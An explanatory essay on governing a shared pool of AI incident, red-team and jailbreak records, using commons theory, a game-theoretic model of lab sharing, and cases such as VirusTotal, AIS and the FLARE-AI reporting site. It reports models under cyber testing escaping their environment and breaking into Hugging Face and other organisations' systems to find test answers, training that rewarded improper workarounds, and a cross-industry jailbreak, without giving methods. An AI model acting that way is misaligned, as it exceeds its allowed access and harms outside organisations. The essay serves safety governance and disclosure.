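# Sharing AI incident and jailbreak data: how a common pool can be governed

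## What a knowledge commons is and which AI safety data it could hold

A knowledge commons is information that a community shares and manages under its own rules, such as Wikipedia or the databases where genome researchers put their results. A commons for AI safety could hold records of how AI systems fail, which are now spread across many organisations. The companies that build the most capable general-purpose models (frontier developers, or "labs") have internal incident reports and the results of their own tests. Outside researchers have records of weaknesses they found by attacking those models, and government institutes that test models have findings too. The basic case for pooling these records is that a failure one lab has seen and understood can still surprise another. Pooling is difficult because some of the records would help an attacker as much as a defender, and because a lab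 that can read everybody else's records has little reason to share its own.

### Pastures, fisheries and knowledge

In 1968 the ecologist Garrett Hardin described a pasture open to every herder. A herder who adds one more animal gets all of the gain but bears only a fraction of the damage to the grass, so everyone adds animals until the pasture is ruined. By this argument, the only remedies seemed to be private ownership or outside coercion.

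The political scientist Elinor Ostrom showed that Hardin's argument covers only a resource without rules. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) distinguishes the open-access pasture that Hardin modelled from the irrigation systems, inshore fisheries and forests that Ostrom documented. In those places, a bounded group of users had made its own rules about who could take what, and many of the arrangements lasted for centuries. A "commons" in Ostrom's sense is a resource governed by such rules, and she drew eight design principles from the commons that endured.

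Ostrom mostly studied what economists call common-pool resources, such as fisheries. It is hard to keep people away from them, and whatever one person takes is gone for the rest. Knowledge isn't used up this way, since a second lab can read an incident report without leaving any less of it for the first. The usual worry is that too little knowledge will be produced. Madison, Frischmann and Strandburg (2018) set out the standard reasoning in *Knowledge Commons*. If people can copy a result for nothing, its producers cannot recover their costs, so they invest less in producing it. Such copying is free-riding, taking from a pool without contributing to it, and the textbook remedies are the same two Hardin proposed, property rights (here patents and copyrights) or the state. Madison and colleagues reply that people have run institutions for making and sharing knowledge for centuries, including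 universities, often without anyone owning the results. Such sharing is therefore possible, but companies competing for the same customers may not behave like university departments.

A knowledge commons still depends on scarce labour. Garrido-Merchán repeats a point made by Ostrom and her co-author Charlotte Hess, that copying a dataset takes no work but somebody has to check, document and host it. In a pool of AI failure reports, the closest equivalent to overfishing would probably be submitting so many poor reports that they used up the reviewers' time.

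### Questions to ask of any pool

Ostrom's group compared fisheries and forests by putting the same questions to each. Strandburg, Frischmann and Madison (2017), in *The Knowledge Commons Framework*, adapted that method under the name Governing Knowledge Commons. They changed it because people must create knowledge before they can share it, and because knowledge has no natural edges. A lake has a shore, whereas somebody has to decide where a pool of information stops, and then enforce the decision through secrecy, contract or law. The framework makes no prediction about which pools will succeed. It is a list of questions that allows a researcher to set one case beside another:

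- Background: which laws and customs surround the pool, and what happens to such records if nobody does anything? For most AI test results, the default is that whoever ran the test keeps them.
- Resources: what goes into the pool, how do people create or obtain it, and what skills and equipment does it take to use? Anyone can paste in a prompt that defeats a model's safeguards. Making sense of the raw log of a long test run takes expertise and a good deal of computing.
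- Members: who belongs, in what roles, and how open is the pool to each of them and to the public? The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body through which some labs already exchange safety information, gives one answer, and a public database gives another.
- Goals: what do the members want from the pool, what obstacles do they face, and what history do they share?
- Rules in use: who decides, and how do people come to hold that position? What must members contribute, what may they take, and what happens to someone who breaks a rule? "In use" means the rules people actually follow, including the unwritten ones. Outside law, such as antitrust law, belongs here as well.
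- Outcomes: what do members and outsiders gain, and at what cost and risk?

Membership and contents are more closely linked in a knowledge commons than in a shared forest. Strandburg and colleagues observe that members often come together to create the resource, so the choice of members largely determines what it contains. A pool with only labs as members would have many test results but probably few reports from people harmed by AI systems.

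They also observe that most commons limit who may contribute, what may be included or who may use the material, and that these limits often help solve the problem that had kept people from sharing. The limits matter more for AI safety data than for most of the cases in the literature.

### Records that can do harm

Copying does not use up Wikipedia, open-source software or astronomical data, and an extra reader does no harm, so the standard advice is to share such knowledge widely, beyond the group that made it. But part of what AI safety researchers know carries an information hazard, meaning a risk that arises from spreading true information. An example is a description of how to get dangerous instructions out of a widely used model. Each additional reader makes it slightly more likely that the description reaches someone who will use it. A pool that holds such data has to attract contributors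 and keep out abusers. These aims conflict, because wide access makes the pool more useful to the people it needs but also easier for abusers to enter.

Mistakes are also harder to undo than in a fishery. If a village expels a member who overfishes, the stock may recover. The managers of a pool can expel a member who leaks, but they cannot retrieve what was leaked. Strandburg and colleagues note that people may be unable to rid themselves of knowledge once they have encountered it. The managers can sometimes make the leaked information worthless by getting the flaw fixed. (A flaw here is any condition or behaviour of an AI system that breaks a safety, security or use policy, whether or not it has caused harm.) How dangerous a record is therefore depends on the date, whether a fix exists, and whether everyone who needs the fix has installed it.

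Garrido-Merchán divides the resources behind AI into five layers, one of which covers "knowledge and evaluation". That layer contains things that need opposite treatment, so safety records should be divided more finely, and six kinds seem enough.

An incident report describes a real event in which an AI system led to harm, loss or a policy violation. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. Red-team findings come from people who attack a system to find its flaws. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards, and a universal jailbreak works across many kinds of request. Dangerous-capability results are measurements of what a model can do in fields such as computer intrusion or weapons, usually with some safeguards switched off. The pool could also hold remedies, including software patches, filters, and the example sets developers use to train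 a model or filter to recognise harmful requests.

| Kind of record | Who holds it | Who would gain from it | What a leak would cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public incident reports | Affected companies, the press, public databases | Other labs, customers, regulators | Almost nothing, since they are already public |
| Near misses | The lab or testing contractor where the event took place | Other labs that run similar tests | Mostly reputation and legal trouble; sometimes an unrepaired weakness |
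| Red-team findings | Labs, hired testers, outside researchers | Labs with similar models or safeguards | Considerable until a fix is in place, small afterwards |
| Working jailbreaks | Researchers, labs, attackers | Every lab whose models are vulnerable | High and immediate, because reuse takes little skill |
| Dangerous-capability results | Labs, government institutes, independent evaluators | Governments, security teams, other labs | Low for a score; high for transcripts that contain the method |
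| Fixes and safeguard training sets | Labs, software vendors | Smaller labs, makers of open models | Low for most patches; higher for training sets, from which an attacker could work out what a filter misses |

The rows are less distinct in practice. A single document often combines a harmless summary with a dangerous appendix, and one event can produce records of nearly every kind, as an incident in the summer of 2026 did.

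### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could break into computer systems. The test environment was supposed to have no general access to the internet, and OpenAI had lowered the models' usual refusals. OpenAI (2026) reported that, without anyone telling them to, the models got onto the internet and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the answers to the test. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion, stopped it, and published an account on 16 July without knowing whose models were responsible. OpenAI connected the intrusion to its models on 20 July and announced this the next day.

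OpenAI's public announcement was valuable to a competitor because it prompted Anthropic to search its own test records, starting on 23 July. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of 141,006 test runs, about one in 23,500, a Claude model got into the real systems of an outside organisation. Three organisations were affected, and the earliest cases dated from April. Anthropic had reached two of the three by the time it published, and neither had noticed anything.

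OpenAI's models had exploited a software flaw that nobody knew about, whereas a misunderstanding with a contractor had left Anthropic's test environment connected to the internet. Because the causes differed, Anthropic did not need OpenAI's technical details. It only needed to know that models under test had reached real systems, and a preliminary statement containing very little that an attacker could use was enough to start the search. This is only one case, and it was favourable because Anthropic had stored its transcripts and could find the relevant ones within a day. A smaller lab might have got much less from the same announcement. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Meta also disclosed a case, and *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (Muncaster, 2026) reports a fourth case at Anthropic in September.

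Companies that only use AI agents also had a stake. Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026), written for corporate security chiefs and reviewed by hundreds of them, came out on 27 July, six days after OpenAI's announcement. Fortune (2026) reported that AI executives were asking OpenAI for more detail. In ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for 'radical transparency' in wake of OpenAI attack*, Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's CEO, wanted the details released for the industry to study. OpenAI published its full technical report on 26 August, five weeks after the first announcement.

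The incident also produced an unplanned result about dangerous capabilities. The UK's AI Security Institute had already found that models such as GPT-5.6 Sol, which was involved in the incident, were getting better at long, multi-step attacks on simulated networks. OpenAI concluded that this ability carries over to real systems. A government deciding what to require of the next model, or a company setting its security budget, can use that conclusion without knowing the attack method.

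Software flaws called for a much narrower audience. OpenAI reported the flaw that had let its models out, and others its review found, to JFrog, which makes Artifactory, a package-management tool that OpenAI ran in its test environment. JFrog needed the details to write a repair, while its other customers needed only the repair. JFrog's *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026) treats the speed of that step as the essential thing. A later flaw in the same product suggests how risky delay can be. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *JFrog security advisory (AV26-867)* (2026) dates that flaw to 28 August, and five days later the US cybersecurity agency CISA added it to its list of flaws that attackers are known to exploit. The advisory does not link it to the July incident, but a pool that held unrepaired flaws of this sort would have very little time to react to a leak.

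The raw logs were the hardest records to share. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) mentions a log of more than 17,000 events. Staff extracted "indicators of compromise" from it, meaning traces that let other defenders recognise the same intruder. Other hosting platforms could have used those indicators at once. The full log also referred to stolen passwords and keys, and Hugging Face kept it on its own machines. It had first tried to analyse the log with commercial AI models, but their safeguards blocked the work because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. Hugging Face reported this to the providers, so the incident also produced a record of safeguards blocking legitimate work, the opposite failure to a jailbreak. It produced no jailbreak, because OpenAI itself had lowered the models' refusals.

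Both labs looked for a middle course between publishing their transcripts and keeping them secret. Anthropic withheld most of its transcripts to protect the organisations its models had broken into, but it promised to release one with light redactions and was in talks to give METR, an independent evaluator, access to all of them. OpenAI brought in METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety, to assess how its models had behaved. The two published their own findings, which other labs could read without handling the underlying material.

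Other developers would perhaps most want the account of causes and remedies. Sabin reports that OpenAI found signs that its training had rewarded models for getting around obstacles by improper means. Any lab that trains models in a similar way could check for the same problem, and an attacker would learn little from the finding. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes several remedies: a new test of how readily a model will compromise infrastructure, automatic graders that reward a model for stopping safely when a task is impossible, and training environments that teach models to distrust unauthorised instructions. It also reports that OpenAI's current system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face, had it been running on these tests. Another lab can build its own versions of these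 tools from such descriptions, but sharing the graders and environments themselves would save it that work.

The near misses happened first, but other labs learned of them last. In late May a team inside OpenAI saw models communicating without permission and reaching the internet when they should not have. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm and, according to Sabin, the staff on call decided that the test could continue. If other labs had heard about the May observations at the time, Anthropic might have begun its search two months sooner, when its earliest cases were only weeks old. But a pool probably would not have received them. Buie-Moltz notes in *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance* that organisations cannot disclose behaviour they never detect. People at OpenAI did detect it, but the leaders who handled a related security problem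 in early July did not see its significance. The warnings became public with the technical report of 26 August. Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed OpenAI earlier that week, and other states' attorneys general had asked the company to preserve its internal documents.

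## Why a lab withholds findings and what makes it contribute

Other labs learned of OpenAI's near misses about three months late, partly because people at OpenAI had not recognized their significance. But even a lab that understands a finding immediately has a reason to withhold it, because that lab bears the burden of reporting it while other labs get the benefit. A simple model of the lab's decision helps show how strong that reason is and what could outweigh it.

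### A model with five labs

Suppose n labs each have one new finding per round (say, a quarter) about how their systems fail. A lab that shares its finding loses c, which covers staff time, the risk of a leak, embarrassment and the fear of lawsuits. Every other lab gains b from reading the report. The lab that wrote it gains nothing, since it already knows the finding.

In an example with five labs (n = 5), each report is worth 3 to every other lab (b = 3), and sharing one sets a lab back 4 (c = 4). If every lab shares, each one reads four reports worth 12 in total and comes out 8 ahead. If one lab withholds while the rest share, it keeps the full 12, while the other four read only three reports each and drop from 8 to 5. Withholding leaves a lab 4 better off whatever the others do, so in a single round all five withhold and get nothing, although each would have preferred the 8.

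Labs that will meet again next quarter have more to lose. Let B = (n − 1)b be what a lab gets from the others in a round, here 12. Let d, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight a lab puts on the next round compared with this one. An impatient lab has a low d, and so does a lab that doubts the pool will still exist next quarter. Finally, suppose that the pool catches a withholder with probability p in each round and then expels it for good. If the other labs keep sharing, the comparison takes three steps:

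1. A lab that always shares gets B − c in every round. With later rounds at their reduced weight, the total is (B − c) + d(B − c) + d²(B − c) + …, which adds up to (B − c)/(1 − d).
2. A lab that always withholds gets B now. With probability 1 − p it is still in the pool next round, with the same prospects as before. If W is its total, then W = B + d(1 − p)W, so W = B/(1 − d(1 − p)).
3. Sharing is the better choice if the first total is at least as large as the second. Multiplying out leaves dp(B − c) ≥ c(1 − d), and solving for d gives:

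d ≥ c / (c + p(B − c))

A lab tempted to withhold just once faces the same condition. With the numbers above, if the pool always catches withholders (p = 1), a lab will share as long as d is at least 4/12, or 0.33, and only a very short-sighted lab would fall below that. If the pool catches a withholder one time in ten (p = 0.1), the threshold rises to 4/4.8, or 0.83. At p = 0 it reaches 1, and no lab that discounts the future at all will share.

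The 0.83 threshold is harder to meet when rounds are longer. With quarterly rounds, a lab meets it by giving a benefit one year away about half the weight of the same benefit today. With yearly rounds, the lab has to give that benefit 83% of the weight, which is difficult in an industry where a model can lose its lead within weeks.

### Contributions have to be visible

The threat of expulsion works only if the pool can tell that a lab held something back, which is difficult for most AI safety records. Nobody outside OpenAI could have known in June that the company had a near miss to report. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) describes the AI industry as opaque in key areas and recommends whistleblower protections and third-party evaluation. Both would raise p in the model.

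A pool can also raise p by tying contributions to public events. For example, it could require labs to share the results of an agreed set of tests with every new model. Everyone can see when a lab releases a model, so others would notice a missing report within days. No public event marks a near miss, so p will probably stay low for those.

A lab can also submit a worthless report. If writing one lowers a lab's payoff by 1, a lab that submits it and reads four good reports gets 11, compared with 8 for sharing honestly. So p has to stand for the chance of noticing a poor contribution as well as a missing one, and somebody has to read the reports closely enough to recognize the poor ones.

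Expelling a lab from a safety pool makes that lab more likely to have an accident, even though the other members lose no reports if it contributed none. They may not want to carry out the threat, and a lab that expects them to relent will ignore it. A milder penalty would be to keep sending the withholder urgent warnings and cut off everything else. If those warnings are worth 4 a round, the penalized lab loses 4 a round instead of 8, and the threshold rises from 0.33 to 0.5 at p = 1 and from 0.83 to 0.91 at p = 0.1. The higher threshold seems tolerable where contributions are easy to see, but a serious drawback where they are not.

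### Rivalry and shared damage

The calculation so far treats each lab as indifferent to how the others fare. In practice, labs compete for customers, so a report that spares a rival a costly failure also helps that rival win business. If each gain of 3 to a rival costs the sharer 0.75 in lost sales, four rivals add 3 to the cost of sharing, c, which rises from 4 to 7.

Damage from accidents has the opposite effect, because when one lab's model breaks into a stranger's systems, customers and legislators may turn against the whole industry. If helping each rival avoid such an accident is worth 0.5 to the lab that shared, helping four rivals reduces the cost, c, from 4 to 2. If it is worth 1, the cost falls to zero and labs share without any threat. The table gives the lowest d at which sharing holds in each case.

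| Chance of catching a withholder in a round | Shared damage (c = 2) | Neither (c = 4) | Rivalry (c = 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.58 |
| 0.5 | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.74 |
| 0.1 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.93 |
| 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

A lab can have reasons both to share a finding and to withhold it, and which are stronger should depend on the kind of record. A model escaping from a test environment would embarrass every lab, so labs probably have more reason to share findings about such accidents than to withhold them. A cheaper way to filter harmful requests is closer to a commercial advantage, so a lab may have more reason to withhold it.

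The model also treats all labs as equal, which they are not. A lab far ahead of the rest might gain only 1 from each of their reports. Its B is then 4, the same as its cost, so no threat of expulsion can make it contribute. This is a problem for any pool that most needs the leading lab's reports.

### Two economic models of security sharing

Economists studied the same problem in the early 2000s, when the US government was encouraging companies to form Information Sharing and Analysis Centers (ISACs), industry bodies for exchanging information about security threats. *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn, 2003) models two firms that each spend money to make a breach less likely. Each firm can share some of what it learns from this spending, which lowers the other's chance of a breach too. The firms end up sharing nothing, even though sharing costs nothing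 in the model and neither firm gains when the other suffers a breach.

The paper's simplest case, in which a dollar of shared work protects a firm as much as a dollar of its own, illustrates the reason. Suppose two firms would each spend 10 alone, and each shares half of its work. Under Gordon and colleagues' formula, each then spends 6.67, receives the equivalent of 3.33 from the other, and is as safe as before. If the first firm stops sharing, the second gets no help and goes back to spending 10. The first still receives half of the second firm's work, now worth 5, so it cuts its own spending to 5. It gains by withholding because the second firm has to spend more. The second firm now spends what it would with no agreement, so it has no reason to keep sharing either.

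This result depends on each firm seeing how much the other will share before it sets its own budget, and on shared information replacing a firm's own effort. In the same model, if an outside body forces the firms to share, their total costs always fall, but their security may not improve. In one numerical example, the chance of a breach rises from 0.185% to 0.194% because the firm cuts its spending by more than the shared information makes up for. The firm is still better off, but outsiders, whose losses the model leaves out, may not be. With AI, much of the harm from an accident could fall on people who are neither labs nor customers, so a pool that led labs to test less could leave those people worse off.

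Gal-Or and Ghose (2005), in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*, reached a more hopeful result by letting the two firms compete. Each firm chooses how much to invest in security and how much information to share, then sets its price. A firm that shares information may lose customers if news of its breaches leaks out. But its information also makes customers more confident in the rival's product, so the rival can raise its price, which lets the first firm raise its own. The more similar the two products are, the more the firms value this relief from price competition. So in this model fiercer competition leads to more sharing, and larger firms share more than small ones.

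These results rest on strong assumptions. If sharing lowered demand for the rival's product, neither firm would share anything. Gal-Or and Ghose also assume that the first bit of sharing brings in more than it costs, so some sharing is to be expected. The incentive to share weakens if security costs grow with sales, because shared information then lowers the rival's running costs and the rival cuts its prices. AI safeguards look rather like this case, because a filter that checks every request adds a cost each time a customer uses the model.

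The two papers differ most on how a firm responds to the information it receives. In Gordon and colleagues' paper, the firm invests less in security, while in Gal-Or and Ghose's it invests more and shares more in return. Gal-Or and Ghose also find that both firms share more when one of them commits itself first. Anthropic's reaction to OpenAI's announcement in July fits their account of how firms respond, but this is only one episode, and Anthropic may simply have feared that somebody else would find its cases.

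Even in the hopeful model, firms that decide separately share less than an industry body would choose for them, and the industry body would choose less than is best for society. Both papers called for empirical work. Gordon and colleagues' evidence was a 2002 survey in which about 48% of respondents said their company notified nobody after a security incident, and fewer than 10% said it notified an ISAC. Three pools with very different rules provide more evidence.

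### Genome data: release as a condition of funding

The Human Genome Project pooled DNA sequences from about twenty centres in six countries. In February 1996 its leaders met in Bermuda and agreed that the centres would put new sequences into public databases, preferably within 24 hours of assembly. Anyone could read the data, including companies that gave nothing back. Under these rules, known as the Bermuda Principles, a centre gave up months of exclusive access to its data.

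The centres contributed largely because the main funders, including the US National Institutes of Health and the Wellcome Trust in Britain, made rapid release a condition of their grants. A centre that held back data put its next grant at risk, and the funders could easily notice. They knew which stretches of the genome they were paying each centre to sequence and could check the database to see whether the data had arrived, so p in the model was close to 1.

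The project published a draft of the genome in 2001 and completed it in 2003. Celera, a company racing the public project, openly free-rode on it by combining the public data with its own and selling access to the result. The centres kept contributing because their funders rewarded them regardless of what Celera gave back.

Custom also helped. Frischmann, Madison and Strandburg (2014), in *Governing Knowledge Commons*, count the genome project among the scientific pools where, by tradition, formal property rights are unlikely to play a key role. AI labs have no such tradition, and their money comes from investors and customers who have not asked them to release findings quickly. Funding conditions could bind the academic groups and non-profit evaluators that test models on public grants, but they would bind a lab only if it depends on public money, such as a large government contract.

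### VirusTotal: a scanner in return for results

VirusTotal is a service that checks suspicious files with many companies' antivirus scanners. Its *Maintaining a healthy community* (2016) describes the original exchange. Anyone could send in a file and get back a report with every scanner's verdict, and the antivirus companies received new samples of malicious software to improve their products. Companies could also retrieve verdicts in bulk through an automated connection.

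Some companies took VirusTotal's verdicts without adding a scanner of their own. In Infosecurity Magazine's *VirusTotal Changes T&Cs to Stop Abuses*, an executive at the security company Trend Micro claimed that some smaller firms had built their business on VirusTotal's data instead of maintaining their own files of known threats. If that is right, those firms were selling the results of their competitors' scanners.

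On 4 May 2016 VirusTotal changed its rules so that a scanning company could receive antivirus results through the automated connection only if it put its own scanner into the public interface. New scanners also needed a certificate or favourable reviews from independent testers. The first requirement let anyone see whether a company contributed by checking the interface for its scanner. The second guarded against empty reports, since a company could otherwise have installed a scanner that detected nothing.

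The penalty was partial. Palo Alto Networks (2016), a security company that bought data from the service, explained five days later that firms which did not share their evaluations had lost unlimited access to the ratings. Subscribers, itself included, could still get all the file samples. The company told its customers that the change did not affect them because it did not rely on VirusTotal for verdicts. It had reason to reassure them, but its account fits the model, in which losing access hurts a firm only as much as the firm needs the data. The rule therefore hurt most the firms that had relied on other companies' verdicts.

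The rule also made contributing easier, because a company supplied its scanner's verdicts without having to publish how the scanner reached them. AI labs could do something similar by letting a shared service run a suspicious prompt through each lab's safety filter and return the verdicts. Attackers would want to test their own prompts on such a service, so it could not be open to everyone as VirusTotal was.

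### Automated Indicator Sharing: free to join, free to take

The US government launched Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS) in March 2016, under a law passed the year before. The programme pools defensive measures and "indicators", such as the internet addresses that attackers use. Federal agencies, companies, local governments and foreign partners can receive them for free once they sign an agreement. The law gives companies some legal protection when they share, and the White House told federal agencies to take part, but contributing is voluntary and a member that contributes nothing keeps its access.

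Few participants contributed indicators to AIS. The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general (DHS OIG) audits the programme every two years. Its *DHS Made Limited Progress to Improve Information Sharing under the Cybersecurity Act* (2020) reports that 2 of 188 participants shared indicators in 2017 and 9 of 252 did in 2018. The later figures come mostly from DHS OIG's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025).

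| Year | Participants | Indicators and defensive measures shared |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 104 | about 180,000 |
| 2017 | 188 | 1.7 million |
| 2018 | 252 | 4.4 million |
| 2019 | 268 | 4.6 million |
| 2020 | 304 | 12.0 million |
| 2021 | 150 | 9.9 million |
| 2022 | 135 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 88 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 105 | 10.3 million |

The contributor counts fit the free-riding model, in which the threshold for d is 1 when there is no penalty for withholding, but free-riding may not fully explain them. Many of the participants may have had nothing to contribute. Others ran into incompatible file formats or asked for training in how to send data back. CISA, the agency in charge, had no dedicated staff for the programme in 2017 and 2018. The programme's manager spent half her time on AIS in the first year and a fifth in the second.

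Participants also gained little from the programme. When DHS OIG asked 17 of them about the data, 11 said that the indicators lacked the background needed to act on them. Only 5 called the programme effective or helpful. In the model this is a low b, and if B falls below c, sharing leaves members worse off even when everybody does it. Because few members contributed, the data was poor, which gave members little reason to contribute or stay.

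The decline after 2020 has other causes too. In a 2024 audit, covered in The Record's *CISA pledges to resolve issues with threat sharing system after watchdog report*, the inspector general blamed the loss of participants partly on the lack of a strategy to recruit and keep contributors. CISA had also paused its outreach in May 2022 without explanation, but that cannot explain the worst of the loss, because the number of participants had already halved in 2021. The number of indicators fell 93% between 2020 and 2022, largely because one federal agency stopped sharing over unspecified security concerns about moving its data into AIS.

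The recovery in 2024 was just as lopsided. One private security platform joined in March of that year and, DHS OIG reports, supplied 89% of the indicators in the collection open to all participants. The platform passes on data as its own customers contribute it, so each extra indicator probably takes very little effort to share. This kind of automation is a cheap way to lower c, but it also leaves the programme, which costs about $1 million a month to run, dependent on one company's willingness to keep sharing.

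More recently, the law itself expired twice, for six weeks in autumn 2025 and again at the end of January 2026, before Congress renewed it until September, according to *The Case for Long-Term CISA 2015 Reauthorization* (2026) from the Washington think tank CNAS. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* notes that a lapse may leave the AIS system itself untouched. But a company deciding whether to build a connection to AIS still has to consider whether its legal protection will last, and that doubt lowers d. The lapses came too late to explain the earlier decline.

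### Remedies compared

VirusTotal got contributions through reciprocity, and the genome project got them through funding conditions. A pool could also charge fees, credit contributors, or pay a cash bounty for each useful report.

| Remedy | What it changes in the model | What somebody has to check | Whom it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reciprocity | A withholder loses future reports | That each member contributes, and how well | Labs that need each other's data |
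| Funding conditions | A withholder loses its grant or contract | That the promised data arrived | Academic groups, non-profit evaluators |
| Fees | Nothing, unless contributors pay less | The quality of each report | Labs, if the discount is large |
| Credit | Lowers c | Who found what | Outside researchers, lab staff |
| Bounties | Lower c by the sum paid | The quality and novelty of each report | Outside researchers |

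A flat membership fee pays for staff but doesn't discourage withholding. If all five labs pay 2, a sharer gets 6 and a lone withholder gets 10, so the gap of 4 remains. A deposit works better. If each lab pays in 5 at the start of a round and gets it back when it delivers a sound report, a sharer still ends up with 8, while a withholder gets 12 − 5 = 7. Sharing is then the better choice even in a single round. A fee of 5 combined with a bounty of 5 has the same effect.

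The deposit also shifts the burden of proof, because the pool can decide on a refund by looking at what the lab submits, whereas it can't expel a lab for withholding without finding out what the lab hid. A lab can still submit its least useful finding and keep the best one. Sharing a finding may also cost a lab far more than any deposit the pool could collect, and a lab that fears losing a major customer over a report will choose to forfeit its deposit.

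Gordon and colleagues proposed a more ambitious scheme in which each firm pays for the other members' losses and receives a fixed subsidy in return. This gives each firm an incentive to share as much as is useful. However, the organisation would have to verify everyone's losses and know how likely each firm is to suffer a breach at any level of spending and sharing, which no AI pool could do today. Gordon and colleagues also warn that badly designed incentives could encourage breaches. A bounty for near misses has that flaw, because a lab that tests carelessly has more of them to report.

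Credit and bounties make most sense for people outside the labs. An independent researcher who finds a jailbreak has no product to protect, and a few thousand dollars or a named acknowledgement may be enough to make writing it up worthwhile. A lab gains some prestige when it is credited with a fix, but the prospect of being publicly linked to a failure discourages it from sharing. The pool can reduce this deterrent by hiding contributors' identities from readers, including other members, while its operator keeps a record of who sent what because it needs to know who contributes. In AIS, CISA similarly needs a company's consent before revealing its identity to other federal agencies.

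For the labs themselves, reciprocity looks like the best starting point, provided it covers records that others would notice were missing, such as test results for each new model. It would do less to elicit reports of near misses that only a lab's own staff know about. For those, a pool has to rely mainly on making reports easy and safe to send.

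## How a flaw report is submitted, graded and passed on

Outside researchers who find a jailbreak usually want the affected companies to know about it, so they need less persuading to report than labs do. They still face practical obstacles. If the jailbreak works on several companies' models, for example, they have to find out who accepts such reports, describe the flaw well enough for each company's staff to reproduce it, and convince them that it is serious.

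### Twelve reporting systems

*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws. Some belong to developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and others to public databases of AI failures or to organisations that coordinate the repair of software flaws. Between June and August 2025, the team also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. Many of the AI researchers they spoke to did not know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels, and even fewer knew of the organisations that coordinate repairs.

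Only 3 of the 12 systems accept anonymous reports, 9 offer a way to make the flaw public, and 8 coordinate with other organisations. Some accept only security vulnerabilities and others only incidents. The shortest form, which OpenAI runs on the bounty platform Bugcrowd, has 7 fields, while the longest, from the US non-profit MITRE, has 53.

A long form can be worth the trouble because it can collect details that developers need. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that to fix a flaw they need to know the model's version and whether the user reached it through a website, a programming interface or another company's product. Most forms collect only the model's name. Recipients also want to know whether the reporter has published the flaw or is about to, because that determines how urgently they must act, but only two of the forms collect this information. The researchers who file reports,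 however, wanted short forms and warned that long ones would put people off.

Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers pass flaw reports on to competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same flaw. A lab has the same reason to withhold these reports as to withhold its own findings. Researchers therefore usually have to notify each company separately. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, estimate that reporting a flaw to a dozen organisations could take a day or more of filling in forms.

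### One form for many recipients

The team's answer is FLARE-AI, an open-source website where a researcher fills in one form and chooses who should receive it. It begins with three yes-or-no questions:

- Has the flaw already caused harm?
- Could someone with bad intentions use it?
- Does it involve child sexual abuse material?

If the answer to the last question is yes, the site does not accept the report, because possessing or sending such material can be a crime. It directs the reporter to the proper authorities instead. The other two answers determine which of four types the report falls under: real-world incidents, security incidents, vulnerabilities or hazards. A jailbreak that nobody has yet misused would be a vulnerability.

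The reporter then sees only the questions that fit the case. Questions about an attacker's methods, for example, appear only if deliberate misuse is plausible. Six fields are required, and a reporter can fill in up to 30. This is a compromise between the two groups the team consulted, and some recipients will still have to write back for details.

The site turns the answers into a file that other organisations' software can read, and it can convert the file into the formats that existing databases use. It suggests sending the report to the developer of any model the reporter names, to security coordinators if it describes a vulnerability, and to incident databases if it describes an incident that has caused harm. The reporter can change the list of recipients, or download the file and send it by hand. By default the site keeps no copy, so a break-in there would not expose a collection of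 unrepaired flaws. Each recipient would still hold a copy and would have to decide which of its staff may read it.

One possible recipient is the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, which has handled reports of software flaws since 1988. It practises coordinated disclosure, which means telling the affected companies first and publishing after they have had an agreed time to fix the flaw. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, a FLARE-AI report sent there enters VINCE, the platform CERT/CC already uses for software flaws, where security staff review it. If they think it warrants action, they arrange disclosure with the affected developers and with companies that build products on the same models. They can also publish a note about the flaw and give the flaw a number in Common Vulnerabilities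 and Exposures (CVE), the standard catalogue of software flaws.

The review by CERT/CC's staff matters because a reporter who finds a problem in one model often hasn't tested the others. The staff can check those models for the same weakness, which a form can't do even if it routes reports well.

FLARE-AI launched as a demonstration on 1 July 2026. It delivered reports to only a few organisations that had agreed to receive them. For other recipients, it produced the file and a list of addresses, so the researcher still had to send most copies. Longpre and colleagues leave it to future research to measure whether the system leads to more reports or faster fixes.

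More reports would mean more work for reviewers. Security researchers in the consultation warned that near-identical jailbreaks, differing by a few words, could flood the recipients. They suggested software that groups reports by meaning. Without it, a site that sends each report to a dozen organisations could waste reviewers' time at all of them.

### One jailbreak, eight products

CERT/CC had already handled a flaw that affected most of the industry. CERT Coordination Center's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025, VU#667211) covers jailbreaks from two reporters. The first jailbreak worked on ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, DeepSeek, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and Mistral's assistant, and the second worked on all of these except Meta AI. Nearly the same wording worked on each product. If the first reporter had told only OpenAI, and OpenAI had kept the report to itself,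 the other seven products would have stayed exposed.

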